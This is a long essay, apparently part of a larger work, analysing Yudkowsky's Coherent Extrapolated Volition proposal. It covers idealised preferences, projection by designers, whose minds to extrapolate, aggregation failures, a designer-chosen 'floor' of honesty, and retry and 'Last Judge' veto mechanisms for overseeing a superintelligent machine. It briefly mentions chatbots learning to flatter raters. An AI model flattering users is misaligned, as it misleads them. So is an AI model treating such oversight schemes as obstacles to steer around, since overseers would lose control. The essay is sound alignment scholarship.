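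Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, his defence covers only part of what CEV would do. It supports "knew more", because knowing where the diamond is gives Fred a true picture of the boxes. It doesn't support making Fred hate Steve less, because hating him less needn't give Fred a more accurate picture of Steve's death. So the best-defended kind of idealisation would not remove greed that is already well informed.

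The defence also depends on giving people an accurate picture of every option, which Sobel had doubted was possible. He accepts that the defence doesn't justify an idealisation that can't do this.

### The rational agent inside the customer

Economists face a similar question when they recommend policies for people who make mistakes. One approach is to correct people's choices for known psychological effects and treat what remains as their real preferences. Robert Sugden and other critics object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside each person.

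Suppose a canteen serves 100 people. On some days the fruit is in front of the cake, and on other days the cake is in front. Thirty people always take fruit, 25 always take cake, and 45 take whatever is in front. A health official might say that the 45 really prefer fruit and that the display misleads them when the cake is in front. The official would then report that 75 people prefer fruit. A baker who made the opposite assumption would report that only 30 do. Both have the same record, so the difference of 45 people comes entirely from their assumptions.

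The official can't find the real preference by removing the effect of the display, because the dishes have to be placed somewhere. If both were equally close, the 45 might choose by colour, or copy the person ahead in the queue. If the official removed those influences too, there might be no preference left. Fred's mistake about the boxes is different because we can describe his aim, getting the diamond, without mentioning the mistake.

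A defender of the method can give up the inner agent and correct only the choices people made under a misunderstanding. Suppose ten of the 45 took cake only on days when they thought the fruit at the back was a decoration, and took fruit when they knew both dishes were food. Their taking cake is then no evidence that they prefer it. The defender can report that 40 people prefer fruit, 25 prefer cake, and the remaining 35 have no settled preference. The official and the baker could both accept this, whatever they think people ought to eat.

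This defence works because it justifies fewer corrections. It doesn't justify correcting the 35 people, and it wouldn't justify correcting Ben, who understood exactly what he was doing when he kept 90 coins. A designer who wanted to go further could ask the 35 people how they would like to choose. If some said they wanted help to eat more fruit, the standard for correcting them would be their own.

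### Testing for projection

An experiment could show how readily people project their own values onto others. Participants would read about a man who is attracted to men but believes that sex between men is wrong, then say whether the attraction or the belief belongs to his true self. If religious conservatives mostly chose the belief and liberals mostly chose the attraction, their own values would probably explain the difference, since everyone read the same description.

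The liberals might think that feelings reveal more about a person than beliefs do. To rule this out, the experimenter could describe a second man, who believes nothing is wrong with homosexuality but feels disgust at it. Liberals who trust feelings would say his disgust was his true self, while liberals who were projecting would switch and choose his belief.

Another experiment could test what people do with power over someone else's choices. Each participant would decide whether a stranger may choose 100 today over 120 in a month, or must wait for the larger sum. Participants would also say which sum they would take themselves and which they wish they would take. If those who most wished they were patient were also the most likely to make the stranger wait, they would be imposing their aspirations on the stranger. The experimenter could then tell participants that the stranger needs the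 money for this week's rent. A participant who was trying to serve the stranger's aims should now let the stranger take the 100.

Projection by a machine may be harder to notice. Suppose a language model has to predict whether people will take a guaranteed 45 or a 50% chance of 100. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so a model that assumes people maximise their average winnings would predict that nearly everyone gambles. If most people take the guaranteed 45, the model has overestimated how well they maximise. A designer who used this model to infer what people want would tend to treat their blunders as deliberate choices.

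Such tests involve quick judgements about strangers by untrained people with little information, so poor results would not show that every procedure must project. A careful designer could keep the judges from knowing what result anyone hoped for, as in the ice-cream test, and could check the predictions with the people they describe. People are alike in many ways, so a judge with no other information may do quite well by assuming that others want what the judge wants. This becomes a mistake when the judge keeps that assumption after learning that the other person is different.

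The results would matter more for a designer who trained a program on ordinary people's judgements about what others "really" want. If those people had projected their own values onto others, the program would learn to do the same, even if its designer had tried to leave out all personal opinions.

### Leaving the corrections to the people

Yudkowsky tries to keep the designer's values out of CEV by using people's own judgements, such as that compassion is better than hatred, to determine which desires count. He thinks a written list of values would be far worse. He imagines human values as a sum of 245 parts. Ten commandments would at best give the machine rough versions of ten of them and leave out the other 235.

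He tests his proposal by imagining that his enemies are building the machine. They are al-Qaeda programmers, clever enough to solve all the technical problems and humble enough to fear that they will ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that could lead someone out of deep errors he doesn't know he is making, and they should be willing to follow it themselves.

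Yudkowsky thinks that people who want his extrapolation to include only Muslims, but can't persuade him to do that, would advise him to include everyone. They would also tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a self who knew more and had grown up farther with the rest of humanity. He would give them the same advice. He applies a similar rule to "Dennis", who thinks he ought to own the world. Anyone may advise the designer, but the designer deletes the adviser's name before reading the advice, so nobody can recommend himself.

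This is a good argument for the fairness of the procedure, because it gives people who hate each other's values a reason to accept the same rules. But they may accept the rules only because each side expects to win. The terrorists want the extrapolation to run until everyone sees the truth of Islam, and an atheist may want it to run until everyone gives up religion. At least one of them will be disappointed. Yudkowsky also assumes the designers are cautious and afraid of their own flaws, and he says he doesn't know whether even they would find something to fight over.

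The terrorists might also object to the list of improvements. They could accept "knew more" but ask why the list has "thought faster" and not "prayed longer". Yudkowsky could reply that if people want their prayers to count, the machine will find this out and change the procedure. But the machine would find out what people want by extrapolating them with the original list. If thinking faster weakened the terrorists' faith, their extrapolated selves might no longer want prayer to count, and the machine would then have no reason to add it.

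Yudkowsky acknowledges that designers have influence. He writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the choice of starting definition could have huge effects. He adds that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could too, because small events often have huge effects. But the bird's influence is accidental and favours nobody's values. The programmers will choose the list of improvements because it seems right to them, so their influence is more likely to favour what they already believe.

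Yudkowsky does refuse to write some of his own values into CEV. Christian Rovner, the early reader who had asked how extrapolation works, worried that a majority could use CEV to coerce a minority, and wanted some rights that no vote could override. Yudkowsky shared much of the worry but would not add a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three of them wrong, and that predetermining the outcome would amount to taking over the world. A designer who leaves out protections he would like to have is at least trying not to project his own values onto others, but people who need those protections then depend on how the extrapolation turns out.

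### The forum and the church

Suppose a woman wants to become wiser. One adviser sends her to an internet forum about rational thinking, and another sends her to church. After a few years of either, she would probably be glad she had gone and would recommend it to others. Her wish to be wiser doesn't determine which adviser the machine should follow, and if a programmer chooses for her, the programmer partly creates her wiser self.

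The machine could send her model to both. This would help with disputes about facts, such as whether prayer heals the sick, because she would hear the evidence from each side. Someone from the forum may be sure that nobody who understood both ways of thinking would still recommend the church, and a priest may be just as sure of the opposite. Neither has seen the result of such an extrapolation, and they would feel equally certain if they were projecting their own views.

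The same thing can happen with a belief about what everyone wants. Suppose most people say that conquering death is not a high priority. An enthusiast for longer lives may conclude that they would say otherwise if they knew more, and want the machine to start working on it at once. The enthusiast could be right about some people, who may believe that a longer life would only mean more years of illness and would change their minds if they learned that it wouldn't. But others may think that a life should end, or that their grandchildren need the room. The enthusiast would need evidence beyond their disagreement to decide that they are confused too. The machine could also ask people why they don't care more about conquering death, and tell them what it knows.

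A more modest procedure would act only on wishes that survive every consistent way of becoming wiser. The forum and the congregation both want humanity to survive, so the machine might protect people from extinction and do little else. A designer with almost any values could accept that result, which makes it a good candidate for reconstruction. But it would not settle most major disputes, such as those over slavery, abortion and taxes. If one consistent way of becoming wiser led some people to defend slavery, the machine would have no mandate to end it.

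### A floor that the designer admits to choosing

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose that designers choose some standards openly and stop trying to derive them from what people prefer. They want every AI system to meet a "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above it, the system may adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much grown children owe their parents. (Their tolerance of custom has a limit, since they call imperial units an offence against science.)

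The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge a business plan by whether the business survives, not by whether the user liked the plan. The other standards are constraints that no amount of success can outweigh. The system may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer. It may not exaggerate a patient's chances, even if false hope would make the patient keep taking the medicine. If it can't help without breaking a constraint, it can refuse.

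They argue that people's preferences often preserve the conditions people say they want to escape. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Among Europeans, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

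Kazeev and Phan attribute this to people's expectations rather than bad character. Where everyone expects favouritism, an honest applicant loses, so using connections is sensible. But each person who does it confirms what the others expect. An AI that taught millions of people to handle bribes more smoothly would make the system harder to change, while one that refused would put some pressure on it to change.

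Some of these figures are not enough to support the argument, because people can think that connections are common, or that bribery is easy, and still hate both. Only the answers about whether a bribe is justifiable show what the respondents approve of. This matters because people trapped in a corrupt system may be like the 100 traders who cheat one another but would all prefer a rule against false weights. In that case CEV might arrive at the same rule as the floor, and the designer wouldn't have to supply it.

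Flattery is a better example. People say they want honest answers, but they tend to rate chatbots higher for agreeing with them, so a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to flatter. AI companies treat this as a defect, which Kazeev and Phan take as evidence that the field already trains systems towards standards that people's immediate preferences don't support.

Kazeev and Phan think that half of their floor is already part of CEV, because no machine could work out what people would want if they "knew more" without being accurate and competent. They disagree with Yudkowsky about the other half. A machine that followed CEV would tell kind lies if extrapolated humanity wanted it to, but a machine with the floor would not. They defend the floor as a set of means that help with almost any goal, and compare it to John Rawls's primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever their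 plans in life.

### Whose floor is it?

Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that their floor is a product of Western, post-Enlightenment culture. They grant that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but they say a standard should be judged by whether it has an external benchmark, not by where it came from. We can compare a factual claim with reality, advice with its outcome, a statement with what the speaker's own model of the world implies, and the enforcement of a rule with the rule. They argue that views about the proper roles of men and women have no such benchmark, so a designer can only add up people's opinions.

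This reply works well for accuracy, because a false claim about a vaccine is false in every culture. But many other standards have external benchmarks too. We can compare conduct with a sacred text, or a merchant's success with his bank balance. Someone still has to decide that the floor should include honesty but not obedience to scripture. Kazeev and Phan say that the people who work on aligning AI have already accepted this choice in practice. Those people have a good deal in common, so their agreement is weak evidence that designers with different values would choose the same floor.

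The argument from useful means gives each of the 100 traders a reason to want the others to be honest, but no reason to be honest himself. The argument is stronger for an AI that serves everybody, since each user has reason to want a system that doesn't lie to them. Some users would also like it to lie to other people on their behalf, and the floor forbids that whether they agree or not.

The floor clearly rules out helping with unlawful greed. The system would not help the trader cheat, because that is fraud. But the four standards don't prevent a landlord from raising the rent as far as the law allows, and a competent adviser would help him do it well. Kazeev and Phan say that systems may also refuse lawful requests that are harmful, but the floor doesn't specify which harms count.

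The same gap appears in one of Kazeev and Phan's strongest cases. They report that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly, and that such punishment remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. They don't want an AI to endorse it. Accuracy would let the system correct a parent who thinks that hitting children does them no harm. But a parent who knows about the harm and cares more about obedience isn't making a factual mistake, and Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals to users. To rule out the advice that this parent wants, the designer needs to add a fifth standard, that a child's welfare limits what parents may do. Most people would probably welcome that addition.

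In 2004 Yudkowsky mocked programmers who arrived with "Four Great Moral Principles" and no plan for what to do if the principles were wrong. Kazeev and Phan also have four standards, but they include a plan for correcting them. They would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let researchers, regulators and the communities it affects challenge it. They would rely on existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes rather than create a new authority. They don't explain who would decide whether a challenge had succeeded.

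The floor's main advantage over a hidden projection is that people can see whom to argue with. Suppose an AI refuses to help a man pay a bribe. If its designers tell him that they decided not to help with bribes, he can dispute that decision, whereas if they tell him that he wouldn't really want to pay it, he has to argue about his own mind with people who claim to know it better than he does.

But Kazeev and Phan also say that the floor reflects the values people aspire to. That is a claim about people's volition, and it needs the same evidence as any other. The man with the bribe may wish he lived somewhere honest, but he may also admire his uncle, whose connections let him skip queues, and hope to be like him.

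## Whose minds, and what evidence, should the procedure start from?

Before extrapolating anything, a designer has to choose whose wants to extrapolate and what to count as evidence of them. Together these choices determine the extrapolation base. The man with the bribe may really wish he lived somewhere honest, but the designer has to infer that from evidence about him, and his wish affects the result only if the procedure includes him.

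Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice of evidence "measurement" and the choice of minds "standing". He adds a third choice, "aggregation", or how to combine many people's views into one decision, and argues that designers can't leave any of these choices to the machine. A machine could later ask people whether to change them, but the initial choices determine whom it asks. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

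A designer can choose whose minds count without noticing, by choosing which evidence to use. Baum describes a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers' settings. Passengers benefit from a fast journey while everyone shares the pollution, but the car learns only from the passengers. In one study he cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed.

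Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 wrote everything that survives from it. A procedure that started from those writings would extrapolate only those ten people, along with whatever they believed about the other 990, even if it was described as including all 1,000.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the traders in a town use false weights. Preachers condemn the cheating, and a statute fines any trader the inspector catches. The cheating, the sermons and the statute are all evidence of what the townspeople want, and so is whatever a model of their minds would show.

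| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | what people will pay or give up | options they never had | mistakes, temptation, fear |
| Speech and writing | ideals, reasons, wishes about oneself | people who left no words | wanting to impress or placate |
| Institutions | rules people want everyone to keep | people with no say in the rules | power, and laws that outlive their support |
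| Models of the mind | motives behind acts and words | which motives ought to count | the modeller's assumptions |

Actions are hard to fake because they require giving something up. A trader who gives up a profit to use an accurate weight gives better evidence of honesty than one who praises it. But a machine that learns from behaviour learns from whoever it interacts with. Microsoft's chatbot Tay soon learned to be obscene from the Twitter users who talked to it. Baum quotes a description by Allen and colleagues of machines that would copy only "morally praiseworthy human behavior". A designer already needs a moral standard to pick out that behaviour.

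People can say they have a wish that none of their actions has revealed, such as Fred's hope to stop hating people. But saying so takes little effort, and people adjust what they say to their audience.

Institutions can show what people want when acting alone would achieve little. In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, Tomasik worries that humanity's extrapolated values would permit a great deal of animal suffering. A reader replied that the people who buy meat from farms where animals lead awful lives also pass laws against animal cruelty. The reader took these laws as a sign that most people care more about animals than their shopping suggests, since the suffering is out of sight when they buy the meat.

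That reading is plausible, since one shopper's choice barely affects a farm, while a law binds every farmer. But a cruelty law that exempts ordinary farming costs voters very little, so one could equally conclude that people care about animals until it becomes expensive. Laws also mostly reflect the wishes of the people with the power to make them, as the traders' rule did when it gave the villagers nothing.

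A model of the mind could show what lies behind all three, such as whether the preacher believes his sermon, or what a servant who never had a choice would have chosen. This is the evidence Yudkowsky wants, but a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, whom the machine would create and then delete. Yudkowsky would therefore limit the machine to models that aren't conscious, though he worries that this could bias the results. For example, it might stop the machine from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

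A designer who can use all four kinds of evidence probably should, because they tend to mislead in different ways. But someone can distort all four at once by changing people's values before the machine collects the evidence. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the machines that learn from it. If a company spent ten years persuading the public that privacy was childish, even a perfect readout of their brains would show that they believed it.

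### Everyone now alive

Yudkowsky would start with all living humans. Arbital defends this as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. If Alice wants her volition to count and Bob's not to, she has no principled argument that should persuade Carol, Dennis or Evelyn, but they can all see that everyone might accept equal weight. Anyone left out would also have a reason to stop the project or rush to finish a rival machine.

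A comment on the Arbital article disputes that equal weight is so obvious. One could instead weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes it a poor way to avoid a conflict with them. This is a good objection to the claim that powerful people will accept equal weight, but a weaker one to the claim that equal weight is fair, because the powerful would find it hard to justify their larger share to anyone else.

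Including everyone means including murderers. Baum quotes Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences", in which case the result could be horrific. A designer could exclude dangerous people, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. But somebody would have to decide who is dangerous, and Baum points out that ideas of madness have changed greatly over time.

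One could try to avoid majority rule by extrapolating each person's volition separately and giving everyone their own wish. Yudkowsky objects that the programmers would then have to permanently decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A collective procedure could result in a switch to an individual one, but he thinks the reverse switch could not happen.

His example is a six-month-old baby, whose mind contains no aim of becoming an adult. Only its genes and its parents' expectations point toward adulthood. If the machine extrapolated the baby's mind alone, it might produce an immensely capable infant. In a collective procedure, the parents' wishes for their child would also count.

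Letting adults decide for infants protects them, but Yudkowsky admits that a later civilisation might condemn him for it. Older children have a better claim to speak for themselves. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Leaving them out could skew the result on subjects where young people think differently, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people.

### The designers, the kind and the generic

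A designer could start from a much smaller group, such as the people building the machine. Arbital gives the best argument for this, though it rejects the idea. If the builders would decide after enough thought that everyone's volition should count, their extrapolated selves can make that decision. Otherwise, the builders would judge it a mistake to have included everyone from the start.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret shows the problem with extrapolating only one group by imagining a version of CEV that extrapolates only the head of the company that builds the machine, and another that extrapolates only men. Everyone else's interests would then matter only as far as those people came to care about them. They might come to care a great deal, but nobody outside the group would have reason to rely on that if the machine could include them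 directly.

Another option is a group chosen for merit, such as Nobel laureates in the sciences. A few hundred minds would be far easier to model than billions. People with similar outlooks would probably disagree less, so the machine could act on more of what they wanted. But a scientific prize rewards discoveries, not kindness, and people with similar careers may share the same blind spots. If the designer tests for kindness directly, the result depends on the designer's idea of kindness, which is why Yudkowsky dislikes giving kinder people more votes.

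He would nevertheless consider such ideas if extrapolating real people gave an unacceptable result. One is an "idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. Another is an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people, all from the nicest 1%.

A generic human would have ordinary human feelings without any particular person's grudges, and nobody could accuse the designer of favouring a neighbour. But much of what people want involves particular others. Real parents love their own children, and a procedure for real people has to deal with the resulting conflicts. One generic parent has no rival, so extrapolating that parent's wishes would not show how two families should share a field. The push towards altruism would also let the designer decide how much people should care about others.

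### The dead, the unborn and other animals

The case for including dead people is that many of them helped make the future possible. Arbital mentions the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote early on about machines more intelligent than people. Arbital would leave the dead out at first because they can't object, and because the living could choose to include them later. There is also very little evidence about most of them. A machine might reconstruct Szilard from his letters, but a medieval farmhand may have left only an entry in a parish register.

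Future people can't object yet either, but they will have to live with the result. Baum points out that the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living. People tend to value distant events less than near ones, so if only the living count, they may use up resources or spoil the climate at the expense of those who come later.

Future people's wishes are much harder to determine, because the machine's own actions will affect who those people are. Suppose it could bring about either a devout population or a secular one, and each would be grateful for the policy that produced it. Consulting future people then couldn't settle which policy to adopt. A designer could avoid this problem by counting only interests that almost any future person would have, such as having breathable air.

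If the number of people who hold a value matters, people may also try to change that number. For example, a faction of 40 people out of 100 would become a majority of 80 out of 140 if it doubled while the rest stayed at 60. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2024 paper by Baum, who works there, mentions fertility policy and even genocide as ways to change a society's values before a machine learns them. One might tell the machine to undo such changes, but Tomasik asks where that would stop, and whether the machine should reduce the number of Catholics because their church discouraged birth control.

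Animals are the hardest case because they can feel pain but can't take part in any agreement. Arbital separates caring about animals' welfare from extrapolating their volitions, because those volitions might be very strange. Animals extrapolated far enough could choose to become tyrants over other animals. If humans would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, the extrapolated humans can give them one. If humans would decide otherwise, including animals at the start would lock in something humans would reject.

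Moret replies that this leaves animals in the same position as everyone except the company head. If anything, their position is worse, because people usually care more about those who are close and similar to them, and already kill and hurt enormous numbers of animals for the small benefit of taste. Moret thinks that if men had treated women as farmers treat factory-farmed animals, we would be even less willing to trust a procedure that extrapolated only men's volition.

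This record is strong evidence that ordinary human concern doesn't protect animals. It is weaker evidence about extrapolated concern, since the buyer of a cheap chicken has often never seen the farm. But relying on extrapolation here means betting that better knowledge would overcome a very profitable habit, and the animals would suffer if it didn't. Moret proposes taking the interests of all sentient beings directly into account, but allows that other considerations might outweigh the case for doing so.

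The danger of strange animal volitions seems to be a reason to protect animals' interests without giving them votes. A designer could, for example, tell the machine not to cause animals severe pain. But that would be the designer's own moral rule, and Yudkowsky wants to avoid building in such rules even when he agrees with them.

### If only a fifth become kind

Yudkowsky raises the possibility that only 20% of people would become kind when extrapolated. He supposes these people could account for all the famous acts of kindness people like to remember, while everyone else stayed selfish.

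Suppose 80 out of 100 such people are selfish, and someone proposes that anyone may do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80 lose nothing under this rule, so in a simple vote it passes by 80 to 20. They might then vote to exclude the other 20 from the procedure, or to make sure that the 20 grew up selfish too.

But CEV weighs wishes by their strength. If each of the 80 wants the rule with a strength of 1, the 20 can block it if each opposes it with a strength above 4. Arbital relies on this to protect animals, since few people would passionately want to hurt them and a determined minority would passionately object. But in its scenario where 90% of people are selfish, the majority enjoy their power so much that even a strong minority can't outweigh them. To do so, each person in the kind 10% would have to care more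 than nine times as strongly as each selfish person.

If the designer includes only the 20, they unanimously reject the rule and the created beings are safe. But the designer picked them because they would reject rules like this one, so their vote is not evidence that humanity's volition is kind.

Choosing this base might still be right, because torturing innocent beings is wrong however many people vote for it. Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting a whole society: people deserve a say in what affects them, and consulting many people gives better results. The second reason depends on a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the vote. A designer who turns to the 20 because the 100 chose badly is using such a standard, and should defend it openly as a moral judgement.

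Yudkowsky leaves the bad result possible because an honest extrapolation might go far enough to reach a kinder humanity, and he would be ashamed to have interfered with one that would have turned out well.

Arbital suggests a compromise in stages:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but drops any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
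4. The contributors vote again, and the machine shuts down if they still say no.

People who would ignore everyone else have little reason to complain if the machine ignores them. In the example, the third stage could reduce the 100 to mostly the same 20 that a kind designer would have picked. It still selects for kindness, but by a principle that the excluded people already accept when it favours them. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, because nobody may turn the contributors' own work against them.

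### A say over wishes about oneself

A procedure that counts how strongly people want things can protect a kind minority, but it can also empower a cruel one. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a version in which delegates for each person bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote. In the paper's example, a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible.

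In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky supposes that the fanatics are 1% of the population and that the hell they want is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to everyone else, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty future is worth 0, which is slightly better. So the other 99% would rather give up the whole future than face the lottery, and the fanatics can demand that they do so in return for not creating hell. Cederborg adds that if the worst punishment is terrible enough, the others would even accept a lesser punishment to avoid the risk of it. Removing the lottery doesn't solve the problem, since any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

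Changing how the machine adds up wishes can make a different person the dictator. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers rescaling everyone's wishes to have the same variance, a measure of how much they differ between outcomes, and then adding them up. Suppose there are a million equally weighted outcomes and Bob wants only one of them. Rescaling puts that outcome about 1,000 units above all the others for him, while the gap between the best and worst outcomes is only about 3.5 units for someone whose preferences are spread evenly. Bob can therefore outvote more than 280 such people, and the number grows with the number of outcomes.

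Cederborg proposes giving each person special influence over wishes about them. The machine would count a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The same rule would apply to everyone in the base. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then not count, and they could no longer use it as a threat.

Among the 100 people, this rule would stop the majority from making the kind minority selfish unless the minority approved. But the rule protects only those to whom the designer gives a say, so it would not protect the beings that the majority wanted to create and torture unless the designer included them.

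The rule also depends on what a wish is about. Suppose villagers want a trader to stop using false weights. If the machine treats this as a wish about the trader, it would ignore the wish, because he would not approve of counting it, and so protect his greed. It would count the same wish if it treated it as being about the villagers' grain. A designer would need a principle for deciding such cases, which include most ordinary conflicts over greed, since one person's gain is another's loss.

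### Advice you would give an enemy

Yudkowsky would give al-Qaeda's programmers the same rule he would follow himself, which is to include everyone. The rule is meant for designers who suspect that some of their moral beliefs are badly wrong but don't know which. A mistaken belief feels as true as a correct one, so they can't protect themselves by following whatever feels right. They need a rule that would save them even if they were the ones in error. "Extrapolate the best people" fails this test because mistaken designers would choose the wrong people, whereas "extrapolate everyone" doesn't require them to choose.

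Arbital applies the same question to the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a machine to provide glorious deaths in battle. They could not have listed their own errors, but they might have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and built a machine that allowed for this.

The argument resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. An obvious objection is that no real designer is behind one. A designer knows that she isn't a terrorist and can see that her enemies' favourite clerics would be a terrible starting point for the procedure. She may want her enemies to include everyone, yet still think that a panel of gentle doctors would be a better starting point than either everyone or the clerics. Her enemies' situation doesn't force her to ignore what she knows about her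 own.

Yudkowsky can answer that she is ignorant in the way that matters. She knows her name and her religion, but not which of her convictions later generations will find appalling, and that gives her a good reason to distrust her choice of doctors.

Including everyone would not necessarily correct her mistakes. As with Condorcet's judges, more voters help only if they don't all make the same error. If almost every ancient Greek accepted slavery, adding more free Greeks to the base would have done little for the slaves. Extrapolation would have had to change the free Greeks' minds, or the designers would have had to include the slaves.

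The argument also appeals to cooperation between enemies. Tomasik doubted that his own cooperation would lead others to cooperate, and preferred promoting his own values to promoting CEV. He later became more sympathetic to compromise, reasoning that someone who insists on everything may get nothing. This gives a designer a practical reason to include people, but only those who could otherwise cause trouble.

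### Three tries

If the machine extrapolates everyone's volition and the designers dislike the result, Yudkowsky says they may refuse to proceed but may not adjust the procedure to get the result they want. Nobody has a duty to help build a future they find monstrous, and in his view stopping leaves humanity no worse off than before. That may be too optimistic if someone else is about to finish a more dangerous machine.

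After stopping, the designers may start again from another base, such as the generic human, and choosing among the results is a form of steering. We can measure this steering in bits, where one bit is the choice in a single yes-or-no question. Someone who can pick freely among n results has log₂(n) bits of influence, so three results give about 1.6 bits and sixteen give 4.

Yudkowsky would allow at least three tries, a number he takes from the tradition of three wishes. He would be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, because designers who fail even once have asked too little of themselves and need to rethink their whole approach. But he thinks it might be better to carry on, despite complaints of rigging, than to let humanity die out.

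The number of bits measures how finely the designers can choose, not how much depends on the choice. If one base leads to a religious empire and another to a secular one, choosing between them takes only one bit. A designer could also exert much of this influence before running anything, by predicting the results of eight possible bases and starting with the favourite. If the predictions were accurate, this would be worth as much as 3 bits, but a count of retries would not include it.

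Repeated tries also make it more likely that a broken procedure will pass inspection. Suppose every version is faulty, but each has a 10% chance of looking fine. The chance that at least one passes is about 27% in three tries and about 72% in a dozen. Arbital warns that a version that passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### The Last Judge

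Yudkowsky would want the Last Judge, who may only approve or stop the predicted outcome, to be tolerant and broad-minded. The Judge could catch a technical disaster, such as a machine built to help people that was about to kill them. This fits his general safety rule of trusting nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do.

Programmers who see the extrapolated result may be tempted to change the procedure until they like what it produces. Greeks who saw a future without glorious deaths in battle might think the machine was broken and keep changing it until the battles came back. Yudkowsky would give his hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers many safeguards to keep them from discovering that everyone would end up an atheist. In a stricter version on Arbital, the Judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would learn that the result had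 failed, but not why, so they could not adjust the next version to suit the Judge.

A veto can still shape the result. Suppose the Judge would accept only one in sixteen of the outcomes that the machine might produce, all equally likely. Any outcome that goes ahead will then be one the Judge likes, just as if the Judge had used 4 bits of information to choose it, but 15 times out of 16 nothing will go ahead. If the designers respond to each refusal by trying another base, they can continue until the Judge accepts an outcome, and the veto gradually becomes a way to choose the result.

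The designers could limit this by appointing a Judge who disagrees with them, allowing few retries, and asking a narrow question. A Judge who only had to say whether the machine was about to kill everyone by accident would need few controversial values.

But that Judge would have to approve the result in the case of the selfish 80%, because the machine has extrapolated everyone correctly, nobody in the base will die, and most of them get what they want. To save the beings the majority wants to torture, the Judge would have to stop the machine on the grounds that torture is wrong regardless of what the people in the base would want.
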